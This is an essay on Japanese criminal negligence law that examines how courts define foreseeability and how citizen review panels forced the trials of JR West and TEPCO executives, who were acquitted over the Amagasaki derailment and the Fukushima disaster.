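# The TEPCO and JR West acquittals and criminal liability for rare catastrophes, including those caused by AI

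## Criminal negligence in Japan and the two disasters

In the Fukuchiyama Line derailment, on the morning of 25 April 2005, a seven-car West Japan Railway Company (JR West) commuter train entered a curve in Amagasaki, western Japan, at about 116 km/h, where the limit was 70, left the rails and hit an apartment building. The crash killed 106 passengers and the driver and injured 562 people, according to Adachi (2025), in *Legislation Governing Railway Safety in Japan*, a transport ministry presentation. Prosecutors charged one man, Masao Yamazaki, who had been in charge of safety. The Kobe District Court acquitted him in January 2012, and the prosecutors did not appeal. Three former JR West presidents, Masataka Ide, Shojiro Nanya and Takeshi Kakiuchi, stood trial separately after a panel of citizens overrode the prosecutors' decision not to charge them. The same court acquitted them in September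 2013, and the Supreme Court made the acquittals final in June 2017. Before the Supreme Court ruled, Kitagawa (2014) wrote in *Railway Accidents and the power of prosecution* that the Kobe judgments had impressed on Japanese society "the limits to pursuing the criminal liability of company officers".

The Fukushima Daiichi disaster began on 11 March 2011, when an earthquake off north-eastern Japan sent a tsunami over the grounds of a nuclear power station owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Water entered the buildings housing the emergency power equipment, the reactors lost their cooling, and hydrogen explosions on 12 and 14 March wrecked the buildings around two of them. The criminal case covered only a small part of the harm, namely the injuries of 13 people in the explosions and the deaths of 44 patients, nearly all after long and badly supported evacuations. A citizens'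 panel forced this trial too. In *東電原発事故刑事控訴審* (2023), a commentary on the appeal, the criminal law scholar Masahide Maeda called it a case at the very limit of what criminal law could reach. The defendants were TEPCO's former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, and two former vice presidents, Ichiro Takekuro and Sakae Muto. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in September 2019, and the Tokyo High Court upheld the acquittals in January 2023. Katsumata died in October 2024, which ended the case against him, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. The Supreme Court of Japan dismissed the remaining appeals on 5 March 2025.

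Criminal liability for a rare catastrophe depends partly on how foreseeable it was, meaning how far a person in the defendant's position could have anticipated the harm. Both disasters were probably foreseeable in the everyday sense. Anyone who runs a railway knows that a train going much too fast round a bend can derail, and since 2008 TEPCO had had an estimate of a tsunami higher than the ground on which the plant's main buildings stood. The courts still acquitted the defendants, so Japanese criminal law must define foreseeability more narrowly.

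### What Article 211 requires

All the defendants were charged with professional negligence causing death or injury under Article 211 of the Penal Code. A person commits this offence by failing to take the care that their work requires and thereby killing or injuring someone. The maximum penalty is five years' imprisonment or a fine of one million yen, according to *過失により人を死傷させた罪について*, the Japanese Ministry of Justice's compilation of the relevant provisions. Killing someone through simple negligence carries only a fine, of up to 500,000 yen.

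Courts interpret "professional" broadly. As Sato explains in *刑法二一一条一項における業務上過失及び重大な過失の概念*, they apply it to any activity that a person carries on repeatedly by virtue of a position in society and that endangers life or limb. An intention to repeat the activity is enough, and courts have extended the term to hobbies. Nobody doubted that it covers running a railway or a nuclear plant. Sato attributes the broad reading to the courts' need to punish careless drivers adequately, since the penalty for simple negligence was so light and a separate offence of gross negligence was introduced so late.

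Maeda's commentary on the final TEPCO ruling, *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定* (2025), divides the duty of care in negligence into a duty to foresee the result and a duty to avoid it. A court can impose the first only if an ordinary person could have foreseen the result, and the second only if some precaution could have prevented it. The prosecution must then show that the failure to take that precaution caused the deaths or injuries.

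The TEPCO charge connects these parts in sequence, as the Tokyo High Court's *業務上過失致死傷被告事件* (2023) sets out at the start of the appeal judgment. According to the charge, the defendants could foresee that a tsunami might rise above the 10-metre ground of the plant, flood the turbine buildings, cut the power, damage the reactor cores and set off a gas explosion, so they had a duty to take protective measures. They allegedly took none and kept the plant running, which led to the explosions and the deaths. If the defendants could not foresee the danger, the rest of the charge fails, because nobody has a duty to guard against what they could not foresee.

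Article 211 also requires an identified person and an identified failure. Maeda (2017) stresses in *ＪＲ西日本脱線転覆事故と死傷結果の予見可能性*, a commentary on the JR West ruling, that the charge has to name the act or omission. A prosecutor cannot argue only that somebody at the top of a railway should somehow have prevented the deaths. The charge against the presidents was that each should have told the head of the railway division to fit the Amagasaki curve with an automatic train stop (ATS), trackside and onboard equipment that brakes a train. This requirement protects defendants from charges too vague to answer, but it also means that a prosecution can fail because it named the wrong omission.

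Finally, the prosecution must prove every element of the crime, including foreseeability, beyond reasonable doubt. In the passage that Maeda reproduces, the Supreme Court in 2025 found nothing unreasonable in the lower courts' conclusion that the prosecution had failed to prove the necessary foreseeability to that standard. It did not hold that nobody could have foreseen the tsunami. A court applying a lower standard of proof could consider the same warning and find the tsunami foreseeable without contradicting the Supreme Court.

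### Concrete foreseeability

Japanese courts require concrete foreseeability, which means the defendant must have been able to foresee the harmful result and the essentials of how it would happen. A general awareness that something could go wrong is not enough.

Hideo Fujiki, a criminal law scholar who later did more than anyone to loosen this requirement, illustrated it in 1957 with an example that Shi (2025) recounts in *危惧感説の再検討*, a study of Fujiki's thought. In the example, stored gunpowder explodes and kills someone. Everyone knows that gunpowder is dangerous, so in that sense the death was foreseeable. But Fujiki argued that knowing a thing is dangerous by nature is too abstract for criminal negligence. Because gunpowder does not go off by itself, the person storing it must also have been able to foresee the outside circumstance that would set it off.

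Some abstraction is unavoidable, though, since no one foresees an accident in every detail. The defendant need not have been able to foresee exactly who would die or when. Under the usual formula, as Maeda describes it, the "basic part" of the causal course must be foreseeable. Maeda explains that courts turn to the causal course when it is hard to say directly whether anyone could have foreseen the deaths, and that the formula is commonly misread as adding a separate element on top of the result. In these cases, courts choose an intermediate event that an ordinary person could not recognise as likely without also expecting the result. If the defendant could foresee that event, the court treats the deaths as foreseeable too.

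In the JR West case the intermediate event was derailment, so the courts could leave out why the driver failed to brake, how many people were on board and what stood beside the track. Justice Yoshinobu Onuki reasoned in an opinion attached to the Supreme Court of Japan's *業務上過失致死傷被告事件* (2017), the decision on the three presidents, that someone aware of the danger of a derailment can naturally foresee dead and injured passengers. In the TEPCO case a tsunami higher than the 10-metre ground was a similar intermediate event, and the outcome of the trial depended on whether the executives could have foreseen one.

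This device makes the prosecution's task easier, but it raises the question of how generally the intermediate event may be described. Everyone in the railway business can foresee that a train will derail somewhere, some day, but perhaps no one can foresee that a train will derail on a particular curve. The appointed attorneys, whom a court names to prosecute when the public prosecutors have declined, argued for a broad description, under which it was enough to know that a train will derail once its driver goes far over the speed limit. The Supreme Court of Japan refused to base the alleged duty on knowledge of that kind, and Onuki wrote that the charge required foreseeability specific to the Amagasaki curve. Much of the outcome therefore depended on how the court described the event, and the word "concrete" does not by itself settle which description is right.

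### The unease theory

A minority of scholars would set the threshold lower. Under the unease theory (*kigukan-setsu*), harm is foreseeable if an ordinary person would have felt uneasy about the possibility of that kind of harm, and the unease was too real to ignore. The defendant need not have been able to foresee how the harm would come about. Fujiki gave the theory its classic form around 1970, drawing on an appeal judgment about arsenic in Morinaga milk powder. In 1973, the court that retried the Morinaga case convicted the head of a factory's production section in words largely borrowed from Fujiki.

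The theory reversed an earlier trend. According to Maeda, Japanese scholars after the war had mostly tried to narrow negligence, so that people doing useful but risky things, especially driving, would not be punished if they took the minimum reasonable precautions. Opinion changed from about 1965, when industrial pollution and contaminated products were injuring large numbers of people, sometimes in ways that scientists did not yet understand. Fujiki wrote about the drug thalidomide, which caused birth defects, and about a mass poisoning from Kanemi rice oil. If negligence required a company to have foreseen how the harm would come about, a company whose product did harm in a new way would escape punishment, however little it had done to check the product.

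His answer began with the observation that every new activity involves unknown factors, and that some of the accidents they cause can be prevented at little expense. Shi traces the argument through Fujiki's writings of 1969 to 1975. Builders add a safety margin to their calculations because they know the calculations leave things out. Fujiki held that if a modest precaution of this sort would have prevented an accident, punishing someone who skipped it is not punishment for mere bad luck, even if nobody could have described the accident in advance. Foreseeability then only has to be strong enough to make it reasonable to demand the precaution. Shi takes the heart of the theory to be a view about fairness, that people who create unknown dangers, knowing that they do not know what may happen, should answer for what does happen, and their victims should not have to bear the harm.

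Fujiki illustrates this with a company that wants people to taste a newly discovered fish but does not know whether it is poisonous. If the company skips a test on cats and the tasters fall ill from a poison the test would have revealed, its staff are negligent. If only a test on monkeys would have revealed the poison, they are normally not negligent, unless the fish plainly resembled a species already known to be toxic. So under the theory, at least in this form, failing to investigate is negligent only when a reasonable check would have found the danger.

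The main objection is that unease has no natural limit. According to Shi, Maeda argued in 1977 that hardly any activity in modern society is free of it, and that attempts to define it precisely work against a theory that starts from vague awareness. Someone who fears only that "something" may happen also has no way to tell which precaution the law expects, whereas someone who fears a poison can test for it.

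Defenders reply that the burden stays fair because faint unease justifies only light precautions. Shi checked this against Fujiki's texts and found that it does not hold consistently. Fujiki allowed the gravity of the possible harm to make the required precautions heavier, and so did the 1973 judgment, which included train accidents among its examples. By 1972 he was writing that general foreseeability could always be affirmed in construction accidents and the like, and that the only question was how large a safety margin to demand. If the foreseeability requirement is always met in such cases, it protects nobody from liability. Prosecutors would then need to show only that a disaster happened and that some measure would have stopped it, which comes close to liability for the result alone. The objection seems especially serious for rare catastrophes, because the possible harm is enormous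 and someone has nearly always felt uneasy.

The courts did not follow Fujiki for long. A later judgment, about an electric scalpel at Hokkaido University's hospital, expressly rejected his unease theory, and courts have generally required concrete foreseeability since. Maeda concedes that unease existed at JR West, in the sense that a train could some day, for some reason, take the curve too fast and overturn. Maeda calls this "very low" foreseeability, too low to require the precaution at issue, because courts weigh how foreseeable the harm was against how much the precaution demands. On Maeda's reading of the TEPCO case, the appointed attorneys were in substance relying on the unease theory, and the Supreme Court confirmed again that unease is not enough.

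Some scholars keep parts of the theory in revised form. Makoto Ida accepts that even a low probability can justify an undemanding precaution, but he requires a link to a definite harm such as death or injury. Takaaki Matsumiya says unease triggers a duty to gather information, and he then asks whether that information would have led the defendant to concrete foresight. Shi doubts that these versions should still be called by the theory's name, because they leave out the unknown dangers that Fujiki developed it to address.

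They do, however, respond to a problem with the prevailing rule. If liability depends on what a person could concretely foresee, people who never look for dangers may be less likely to be held liable than people who do. Maeda, who opposes the unease theory, thinks this complaint has considerable force. In Maeda's view, a nuclear plant operator who ran no simulations of earthquake or tsunami accidents, and set up no department to collect information about hazards, could well be criminally negligent if disaster struck.

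### No offence for companies

Courts apply the test of foreseeability, however it is defined, to each person separately. The Penal Code has no offence of corporate homicide, and Article 211 does not apply to companies, so neither JR West nor TEPCO could be prosecuted for the deaths.

Japanese law does punish companies for some other offences. The Fire Service Act makes it a crime to let hazardous materials escape through professional negligence and so create a danger of fire. Unlike Article 211, it also allows the court to fine the company when an employee commits the crime in the course of the company's business.

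In the JR West case, the appointed attorneys argued that a railway company must study accidents constantly and prepare for every situation that could arise. Maeda accepts that a railway bears a heavy responsibility of this kind, and that JR West's analysis of the risk of overturning fell below what people could expect of a large operator. But the courts held that this responsibility belonged to the company as an operator and could not make up for missing proof against an individual. A large firm divides up knowledge and authority, so the person with the power to order a precaution may never have seen the facts that made it urgent. The company's shortcomings do not together establish that any one person was negligent.

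Fujiki had proposed a theory of enterprise liability that addressed this problem too. A court would first judge the company's activity as a whole against a standard of conduct, then assign responsibility to individuals according to their position, with the largest share going to those at the top. Scholars have debated the idea for decades, but most still treat a company's social responsibility as separate from any individual's criminal guilt. People outside universities have found this separation harder to accept. When Yamazaki was acquitted, an editorial in The Japan Times (2012) complained that trials of individual employees do not address their companies' structural problems, and called for a new legal procedure.

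## How citizen panels forced the trials

Japanese prosecutors have wide discretion over whether to charge a suspect, and they normally bring charges only when they are nearly certain of a conviction. The JR West presidents and the TEPCO executives stood trial because, in each case, a Prosecution Review Commission, a panel of 11 citizens drawn by lot, overruled the prosecutors by voting twice to indict.

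### From advice to binding votes

The commissions date from the American occupation after the Second World War. The occupation authorities wanted to make prosecution more democratic, as the legal scholar Mari Hirayama (2020) recounts in *検察審査会の強制起訴制度施行後11年と今後の展望を考える*. They proposed that Japan elect its prosecutors or adopt the grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether to indict. Japanese officials objected to both. One negotiator recalled in 1949 that they had pleaded repeatedly to be spared the grand jury, partly because they thought the public trusted professional judges more than jurors. The Japanese side came up with the commission as a substitute, and the law creating it took effect in July 1948.

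A commission, the substitute for a grand jury, reviews only decisions not to charge, whereas a grand jury considers a case before anyone is indicted. A suspect who thinks prosecutors were wrong to bring a charge has to rely on the courts. *Reflections on the TEPCO Trial* (Johnson, Fukurai and Hirayama, 2020) reports that most prosecutors thought this arrangement suited them better than an American-style grand jury.

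For about sixty years prosecutors could also ignore the commissions' votes. Between 1949 and 2001 they brought charges in only about 7 per cent of the cases a commission asked them to reconsider. A government council on justice reform recommended in 2001 that some votes be binding. Parliament amended the law in 2004, and the change took effect on 21 May 2009. According to a note to the Japanese courts' statistics on the commissions, it applied to any case in which a commission voted for indictment on or after that date, so it could cover accidents that were already several years old.

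### The procedure

A review begins when a victim, a bereaved relative or someone who filed a criminal complaint asks for one. A commission can also open a review itself by majority vote. Its members come from the electoral roll and serve for six months. They can question prosecutors, call witnesses and consult a lawyer, although they seldom use a lawyer at this first stage. In 2018, by Hirayama's count, commissions took on a legal adviser for only 43 of the 2,329 suspects whose reviews they closed.

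The commission then passes one of three resolutions. With at least six votes, it can find that the decision not to charge was proper or that it was improper. With at least eight, it can find that indictment is proper. Prosecutors must reconsider after either of the last two findings, but only a finding that indictment is proper can lead to a forced indictment, a prosecution that goes ahead even though prosecutors refused to charge.

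If the prosecutors refuse again, or do not respond within three months, the commission holds a second review. This time it must have a legal adviser and must hear the prosecutors' views before voting to indict. If eight members again vote for indictment, the decision is binding. The appointed attorneys then file the charge and conduct the trial and any appeals. Their position is difficult because they take over a case that the prosecutors chose not to bring. Hirayama notes that the attorneys need the police and prosecutors for any further investigation, that it is unsettled how far prosecutors must help, and that a cap on fees leaves the attorneys poorly paid.

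Very few cases reach this stage. In 2018, commissions agreed with the prosecutors about 1,958 of the 2,329 suspects and found indictment proper for three.

### How the two cases reached court

The first forced indictment concerned a crush on a footbridge in Akashi, near Kobe, which killed 11 people after a fireworks display in 2001. A commission forced the prosecution of the deputy chief of the local police station. The courts never decided whether he had been negligent, because they found that the time limit for prosecuting him had expired. The Supreme Court ended the case on that ground in 2016.

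In the JR West case, which came next, prosecutors had charged only Yamazaki, the man in charge of safety. In October 2009, five months after the votes became binding, a commission in Kobe voted that the three former presidents should be indicted. Prosecutors again refused to charge them in December, and in March 2010 the commission voted a second time to indict. Yamazaki's trial had not yet ended, so the citizens could not know that the court would acquit him, though prosecutors had thought it safe to charge him.

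The TEPCO case took longer and began with a dispute over which prosecutors should handle it. In June 2012, 1,324 residents of Fukushima filed a criminal complaint with their local prosecutors against 33 TEPCO executives and government officials. On 9 September 2013 the prosecutors announced that they had moved the case to Tokyo, and a few hours later the Tokyo office announced that it would charge nobody. Prosecutors justified the move by pointing out that the executives lived in Tokyo, that the office there had more staff and that an earlier TEPCO case had moved in the same way. Johnson and colleagues are more convinced by the simpler explanation that senior prosecutors did not want the case charged and hoped to keep it away from a commission of Fukushima citizens.

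In July 2014 the Tokyo No. 5 commission found that Katsumata, Takekuro and Muto should be indicted. The prosecutors had concluded that TEPCO's senior managers were not adequately informed that a large tsunami was possible. In response, the commission pointed to a 2008 meeting at which the company's president and other senior managers received material on that possibility, according to a summary by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, *Japan: Review panel recommends prosecution of TEPCO president*. At this stage, the disagreement was largely about what the executives could have known.

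In January 2015 the prosecutors refused again, citing insufficient evidence. The commission took its second vote on 17 July and made it public at the end of the month. Members serve for only six months, so this was a different group from the one that had voted a year earlier. Both groups were drawn from Tokyo residents, not from the evacuated area, and both reached the same view. Reuters' *Tokyo Electric executives to be charged over Fukushima nuclear disaster* (2015) called a conviction unlikely but noted that the executives would now have to appear in court and give evidence. The appointed attorneys brought the charge in February 2016, and the trial ran for 38 sessions between June 2017 and September 2019.

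### What the low conviction rate can show

By mid-2020 commissions had forced nine cases against 13 defendants, and courts had convicted two of the defendants. One was a small-town mayor in Tokushima, who had to pay 9,000 yen (about $90) for assaulting a female employee. The other was a judo instructor in Nagano, who received a suspended one-year sentence for professional negligence causing injury after he threw a boy in a class and injured his head. The railway and nuclear cases involved the same kind of offence, but the instructor had caused the injury directly. Japan's overall conviction rate is 99.89 per cent, and it is still about 97 per cent when the defendant denies the charge, according to Hirayama.

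Few cases have followed. The courts' statistics, which run to the end of 2025, record one vote to indict in 2020, over online rumours that falsely linked a company to a notorious road-rage case, and one in 2023. Since 2009 the cases of 66 suspects have reached the second stage, where citizens can compel a trial. About three quarters of them ended without a vote to indict, some because the review closed for other reasons.

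After the TEPCO acquittals, prosecutors said that the court had agreed with them. The total of two convictions among 13 people indicted is a shaky basis for judging the commissions, although it looks poor. Two of the 13 never received a verdict on their guilt: the Akashi policeman and a Chinese fishing captain who had gone home and could not be served with the indictment. Of the nine people acquitted, six were the JR West presidents and the TEPCO executives. Each group was tried together, largely on common evidence, so these acquittals were closer to two failures than to six. By mid-2020, seven cases had produced a verdict, and two of those verdicts were convictions.

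Case selection is a more basic problem. Prosecutors charge the cases they expect to win, and a commission sees only those they have turned down. When a commission objects, prosecutors sometimes bring the charge themselves, as they did for 24 of 102 suspects in 2020, according to a table that Hirayama compiled. This probably tends to remove the stronger of the rejected cases. Prosecutors have twice refused to charge the cases that end in a forced indictment, so a conviction rate close to the usual one would be surprising. A very high rate would be alarming, because it would mean that prosecutors had been dropping cases they could easily have won.

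The citizens also apply a different test from prosecutors, who ask whether a conviction is highly likely. The commissions seem to ask something closer to whether a court should decide the case. An acquittal may mean that a commission misjudged the evidence, but it is also compatible with a case that deserved a trial and failed on reasonable doubt. Hirayama, drawing on earlier work with Johnson, points out that almost any pattern of results can be read in the prosecutors' favour. Few requests for review, many requests but few votes to indict, and acquittals in forced trials can all be taken as evidence that the prosecutors were right. None of this proves that the commissions chose well. Judging that requires looking at the evidence in each case and at what the court found missing.

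### Whether forced trials are worth their cost

Johnson and colleagues defend the TEPCO trial mainly for what it made public. Police and prosecutors had not used search warrants or arrests, on the grounds that TEPCO was cooperating. At the trial, the appointed attorneys produced internal emails and memos showing that executives had been told of risks and advised of countermeasures long before 2011, and witnesses described a reluctance to act. Some of this had been unknown or denied, and people suing TEPCO and the government have since used it. Johnson and colleagues also argue that the evidence proved the executives guilty beyond reasonable doubt. No court that heard the criminal case accepted that claim, but the argument about disclosure does not depend on it.

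Disclosure is still an awkward reason for putting particular people on trial, because the public learns as much from the documents whether or not the defendants are guilty. The facts can also come out in other ways. Japan's parliament held its own inquiry into the disaster, and Herber compares its findings with those of the prosecutors and the commission in *The 2011 Fukushima Nuclear Disaster*. The trial added to what was known, but much of the burden fell on three elderly men.

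The argument from democratic control better explains why this should be a matter for criminal courts at all. When prosecutors drop a case against a powerful person, the public usually has no way to test the decision. Five of the nine forced cases, with nine of the 13 defendants, involved alleged wrongdoing by political, governmental or corporate elites. Some scholars also hope that forced indictments will weaken the assumption that anyone prosecutors charge must be guilty. Hirayama cites Akira Goto, who thought the system might encourage a willingness to bring doubtful cases to court and let judges decide, with acquittal as an ordinary outcome.

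For the defendant, though, an acquittal may come very late. The JR West presidents waited more than seven years after the second vote for the Supreme Court to clear them. The TEPCO case took nearly ten, and Katsumata died before it ended. Hirayama cites an older and worse example, the Kabutoyama case of 1974. Prosecutors had released a nursery school teacher, but a commission's vote, then only advisory, led to her rearrest and a homicide charge, and the courts took until 1999 to acquit her for good. Hirayama also suspects that some citizens vote to indict because they want to force the powerful to face a judge, or because they see the indictment itself as a sanction, which would mean punishing defendants before anything has been proved.

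Hideaki Kawasaki, a scholar of criminal procedure, asked in a 2017 essay whether the commissions were overzealous. As Hirayama summarises his objection, a suspect who has persuaded prosecutors not to charge can lose that benefit in a commission proceeding where the suspect has no right to be heard. Kawasaki would keep the commissions but give suspects a right to appear and to have a lawyer, at public expense if necessary. He would also open the prosecutors' evidence and internal reasoning to scrutiny. These changes would meet much of the complaint about fairness but would do little to shorten the trials.

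Commissions also deliberate in private, and even the people who ask for a review cannot learn what evidence the members examined. Hirayama wants commissions to explain themselves better, and thinks on balance that they could reasonably be a little more active. They forced no indictment for five years after the TEPCO vote, and Hirayama suggests that the run of acquittals may have discouraged them.

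An editorial in the Sankei Shimbun, a conservative newspaper, attacked the TEPCO vote, accusing the commission of assuming that society could be free of risk. On this view, the threat of prosecution makes companies and officials too cautious to take risks that benefit everyone. Johnson and colleagues reply that a nuclear accident can be catastrophic, and that companies' existing incentive to take too much risk is more harmful. A company can lose no more than it owns, so it does not bear the full cost of a larger disaster. This is a serious argument for some outside pressure on such companies, but it does not establish that the pressure should fall on an individual executive, who may have had little to gain from the risk.

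The commissions' power ended with the indictment, so the citizens who thought these cases deserved a trial had no say in the verdicts. Professional judges alone decided what the defendants could have foreseen. Japan does have mixed courts in which citizens sit beside professional judges, but only for the most serious crimes, which do not include professional negligence. Johnson and colleagues doubt that a mixed court would clearly have convicted the TEPCO executives, since at least one professional judge has to join any majority for conviction.

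## JR West: the curve without an automatic train stop

The judges in the JR West cases had to decide whether anyone running the railway could have identified one curve in Amagasaki as dangerous before a train overturned there. The danger was easy to calculate after the crash, but nobody at the company had done so beforehand, and both prosecutions failed largely for that reason.

### How the curve became dangerous

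In the 1990s JR West rebuilt the tracks near Amagasaki station so that Fukuchiyama Line trains could run through to the new Tozai Line, which opened in March 1997. The new layout took the line over the Tokaido main line on a bridge and reduced the radius of the curve on the approach from 600 to 304 metres. JR West cut the speed limit on the curve from 95 to 70 km/h. Trains began using the new curve on 21 December 1996.

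Halving the radius of a curve doubles the outward force on a train at a given speed. According to the Kobe District Court's 2012 judgment on Masao Yamazaki, the front car of the crash train would start to overturn on the rebuilt curve at about 105 to 110 km/h. A rough calculation from the court's figures, assuming the same banking, gives around 140 km/h for the old curve. The limit on the straight track before the curve was 120 km/h, so a driver who kept to that limit and forgot to brake would probably have got round the old curve but could overturn the train on the new one.

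JR West could have noticed this as early as March 1991, when it decided on the new layout and also raised the line's top speed from 100 to 120 km/h. The court found no evidence that anyone had considered the two decisions together, or that the company had a design standard relating curves to the speed of approaching trains.

On the morning of the crash, the driver overran the stopping point at Itami, the last stop before Amagasaki, by about 72 metres, backed up and left about 80 seconds late. According to workshop slides published by JTTRI, a Japanese transport research institute, investigators believed that the driver was then listening to the conductor talk to the dispatcher and thinking of excuses, for fear of the retraining that drivers regarded as punishment. Drivers normally began braking about 650 metres before the curve, but this driver let the train coast. The court found that it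 entered the curve at about 115 km/h.

An ATS that checked the train's speed would have prevented the crash. JR West used two kinds. In the more advanced one, ATS-P, a trackside device sends the train the distance to the curve and its speed limit, and the onboard equipment brakes if the train is going too fast to slow down in time. The simpler ATS-SW times the train between two points on the track and applies the emergency brake if the time is too short. The crash train carried the onboard parts of both, but the curve lacked the trackside parts, which would have cost about 0.8 to 1.2 million yen. JR West was already installing ATS-P along this part of the line, including the curve, and it came into use in June 2005, two months after the crash.

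### The case against Yamazaki

Prosecutors charged Yamazaki on 8 July 2009, when he was JR West's president, as The Japan Times reported in *JR West president indicted over crash*. The charge concerned his time as head of the railway division, from June 1996 to June 1998, which put him in charge of safety when the curve opened. The prosecutors claimed that he had actually known a train could derail there, and asked for three years' imprisonment.

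They also argued that nobody at JR West had considered whether this curve needed ATS. Since no one had warned Yamazaki, they had to show that he had recognised the danger himself. They relied mainly on the tightness of the curve, the new timetable and a recent derailment in Hokkaido.

When JR West equipped a busy line with ATS-P, its practice was to include curves with a radius under 450 metres. The rebuilding brought the Amagasaki curve within that class. But radius was a poor guide to danger, so knowing the practice would not have shown anyone which curves could overturn a train. A formula published in 1972 by an engineer named Kunieda estimates how close a train comes to overturning on a curve by adding up the effects of outward force, vibration and wind. At a value of 1, the inner wheels carry no weight. After the crash, the transport ministry told railways to treat 0.9 as the danger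 level, assuming that a train enters the curve without slowing down. The Amagasaki curve scored 1.33. By the time Yamazaki left in 1998, JR West had fitted ATS-P to 65 curves, none of which reached 0.9 on that measure.

The March 1997 timetable increased the number of inbound rapid trains from 34 to 94 a day. Prosecutors said this raised the danger, because a crowded timetable pushes drivers to make up lost time. The court found that the same timetable had given the trains more slack. The fastest scheduled run from Itami to Amagasaki rose from 4 minutes 50 seconds in March 1996 to 6 minutes, and drivers could keep to time without going much above 100 km/h on the straight. JR West later removed the slack in a series of revisions, and in December 2003 it added a stop. By 2005 the schedule of the train that crashed had no spare running time. Most of the pressure that investigators blamed for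 the driver's state of mind therefore came after Yamazaki had left his post.

The derailment in Hokkaido looks more damaging. On 4 December 1996, less than three weeks before the Amagasaki curve opened, a drowsy driver let a freight train run down a long slope on the Hakodate Line. The train reached a 300-metre curve at about 118 km/h, where the limit was 60, and 20 wagons derailed. On 25 December Yamazaki attended a meeting where a document listed the derailment as an accident that ATS-P could have prevented.

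The court thought the resemblance superficial. The freight train had sped up downhill to far above the limit for its track, whereas the track before the Amagasaki curve was flat. Since 1961, railways had recorded six derailments caused by excessive speed on curves. Five involved locomotives or freight wagons on downhill stretches of quiet lines, and in the sixth a passenger train derailed towards the inside of the curve without overturning. The freight company responded to the 1996 accident with equipment to catch trains running away downhill, but no railway in Japan fitted ATS to its curves because of the accident.

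The court also cited two pieces of evidence about whether people in the industry could recognise the danger. Drivers who had worked the line in those years testified, some for the prosecution, and none said they had feared a derailment at the curve. On the day of the crash, JR West published an estimate that the train would have had to reach 133 km/h to overturn. That was far above the true figure because the calculation left out vibration and used the centre of gravity of an empty car. The court concluded that even if Yamazaki had known every fact on the prosecutors' list, he would not have known, or easily come to know, that this curve was dangerous.

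In their closing argument the prosecutors fell back on a weaker claim. They said it was enough that Yamazaki could foresee a driver entering the curve too fast for some reason, sooner or later. The court agreed that the deaths were foreseeable in that sense, but thought the degree of foreseeability was quite low and differed little from mere unease. It decided that this could not oblige a safety chief to single out the curve and order ATS for it ahead of the work already expected on the whole line. The court said people could fairly criticise Yamazaki for a lack of foresight, but that this did not make him guilty of a crime.

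### The three presidents

The three former presidents, Ide, Nanya and Kakiuchi, were charged with failing to tell the head of the railway division to fit ATS at the curve. Ide allegedly should have done so at the time of the rebuilding and the new timetable, and Nanya when he became president in April 1997. Kakiuchi allegedly should have given the curve priority in September 2003, when he approved ATS for the line, or at the latest when the timetable changed that December.

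The Kobe District Court acquitted them on 27 September 2013. A Japan Times editorial on the ruling noted that the court had found ATS at the curve technically and financially easy to install, so the acquittals did not rest on cost. The Osaka High Court upheld the acquittals on 27 March 2015, and the Supreme Court of Japan did so unanimously on 12 June 2017. The Supreme Court's reasons are short and vary in strength.

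Before the crash, the law required equipment that stopped a train at a red signal, but not ATS on curves or ATS that checked speed. The transport ministry added curves to the rule in 2006. The lack of a legal requirement carries some weight, because a company has little reason for alarm when a regulator has looked at a problem and imposed no duty. But it cannot be decisive, because the Supreme Court held in 1990, in a case about a fire at the Sennichi department-store building, that those responsible should have taken every possible step to stop a fire spreading, whether or not a statute required it.

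Most railways had no ATS on their curves. Only three companies of the former national railway, including JR West, and 13 of 113 private railways had fitted any. The Kobe District Court found in Yamazaki's case that several of the 13 had placed the equipment where it could not have slowed a speeding train before the curve. JR East, the largest of the three, had ATS on only 591 of its 17,237 curves with speed limits. An entire industry can be careless, but the legal test is what an ordinary person in the defendant's position would have done, and the conduct of other railways is good evidence of that.

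No railway chose which curves to equip with ATS by calculating the risk of overturning. This is probably the most important of the reasons, because it explains why companies that were spending money on ATS did not see the danger. It is also the reason most open to the complaint that the courts were excusing ignorance.

The Supreme Court also relied on how JR West divided its work. The head of the railway division was responsible for decisions about ATS, and the presidents had little opportunity to learn about individual curves. Alone, this would be a worrying ground for acquittal, since a company could protect its president by delegating safety to a subordinate. But here the subordinate had not known of the danger either. At Yamazaki's trial, prosecutors had argued that only he was in a position to combine what different departments knew. The Kobe court answered that they had not proved this,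 and that their failure to find anyone else who could have given the order did not justify lowering the standard for him.

JR West had more than 2,000 curves with a radius of 300 metres or less, and nobody in the organisation thought the one at Amagasaki was more dangerous than the rest. The Supreme Court concluded that the presidents could not have recognised it as especially dangerous among so many.

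The number of curves "similar" to the one at Amagasaki depends on which feature is compared. The speed limit there dropped by 50 km/h, from 120 to 70, and according to the figures in the Yamazaki judgment, only three other curves without ATS on JR West's network had a drop as large. Somebody who had sorted the curves by this feature would have had only four to check individually. The prosecutors made a version of this argument against Yamazaki. The court replied that the drop was not a reliable sign of danger either. JR Central had begun in 1998 to fit ATS where trains had to slow by at least 40 km/h, and at all five curves it chose this way, a train that failed to brake would probably have stayed upright. That is a fair answer to the claim that the drop made the danger obvious, but it is less convincing against the claim that the drop was a reason to check the curve, and this seems the weakest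 part of the courts' case for acquittal.

### Why the hotel-fire rulings did not apply

The appointed attorneys tried to avoid the comparison between curves by arguing that it was enough to know that once a driver greatly exceeds the speed limit, a train will derail. They took the wording from cases in which the Supreme Court had upheld the convictions of people who ran hotels.

The best known is the fire at the Hotel New Japan in Tokyo on 8 February 1982. It killed 33 people, injured 34 and destroyed the ninth and tenth floors, according to Tokyo University of Science's *Hotel New Japan, Chiyoda ward, Tokyo*. The hotel's president could not have known when, where or how a fire would start. The Supreme Court of Japan nevertheless dismissed his appeal in 1993. It reasoned that a hotel always carries a danger of fire and that he knew the precautions were inadequate, so he could easily foresee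 that guests who did not know the building might die once a fire broke out. The court had reasoned the same way in 1990 about the Kawaji Prince Hotel, where a director who ran the business with her husband had appointed no fire-prevention manager.

Critics have long said that the word "once" in this formula hides a gap between the concrete foreseeability the courts claim to require and the abstract knowledge that a fire may start some day, somewhere, from some cause. Masato Okabe, a criminal law scholar, quotes this criticism in *福知山線列車脱線転覆事故最高裁決定*, a note on the JR West decision. If the courts could overlook the gap for hotels, the attorneys had some reason to expect them to do the same for railways.

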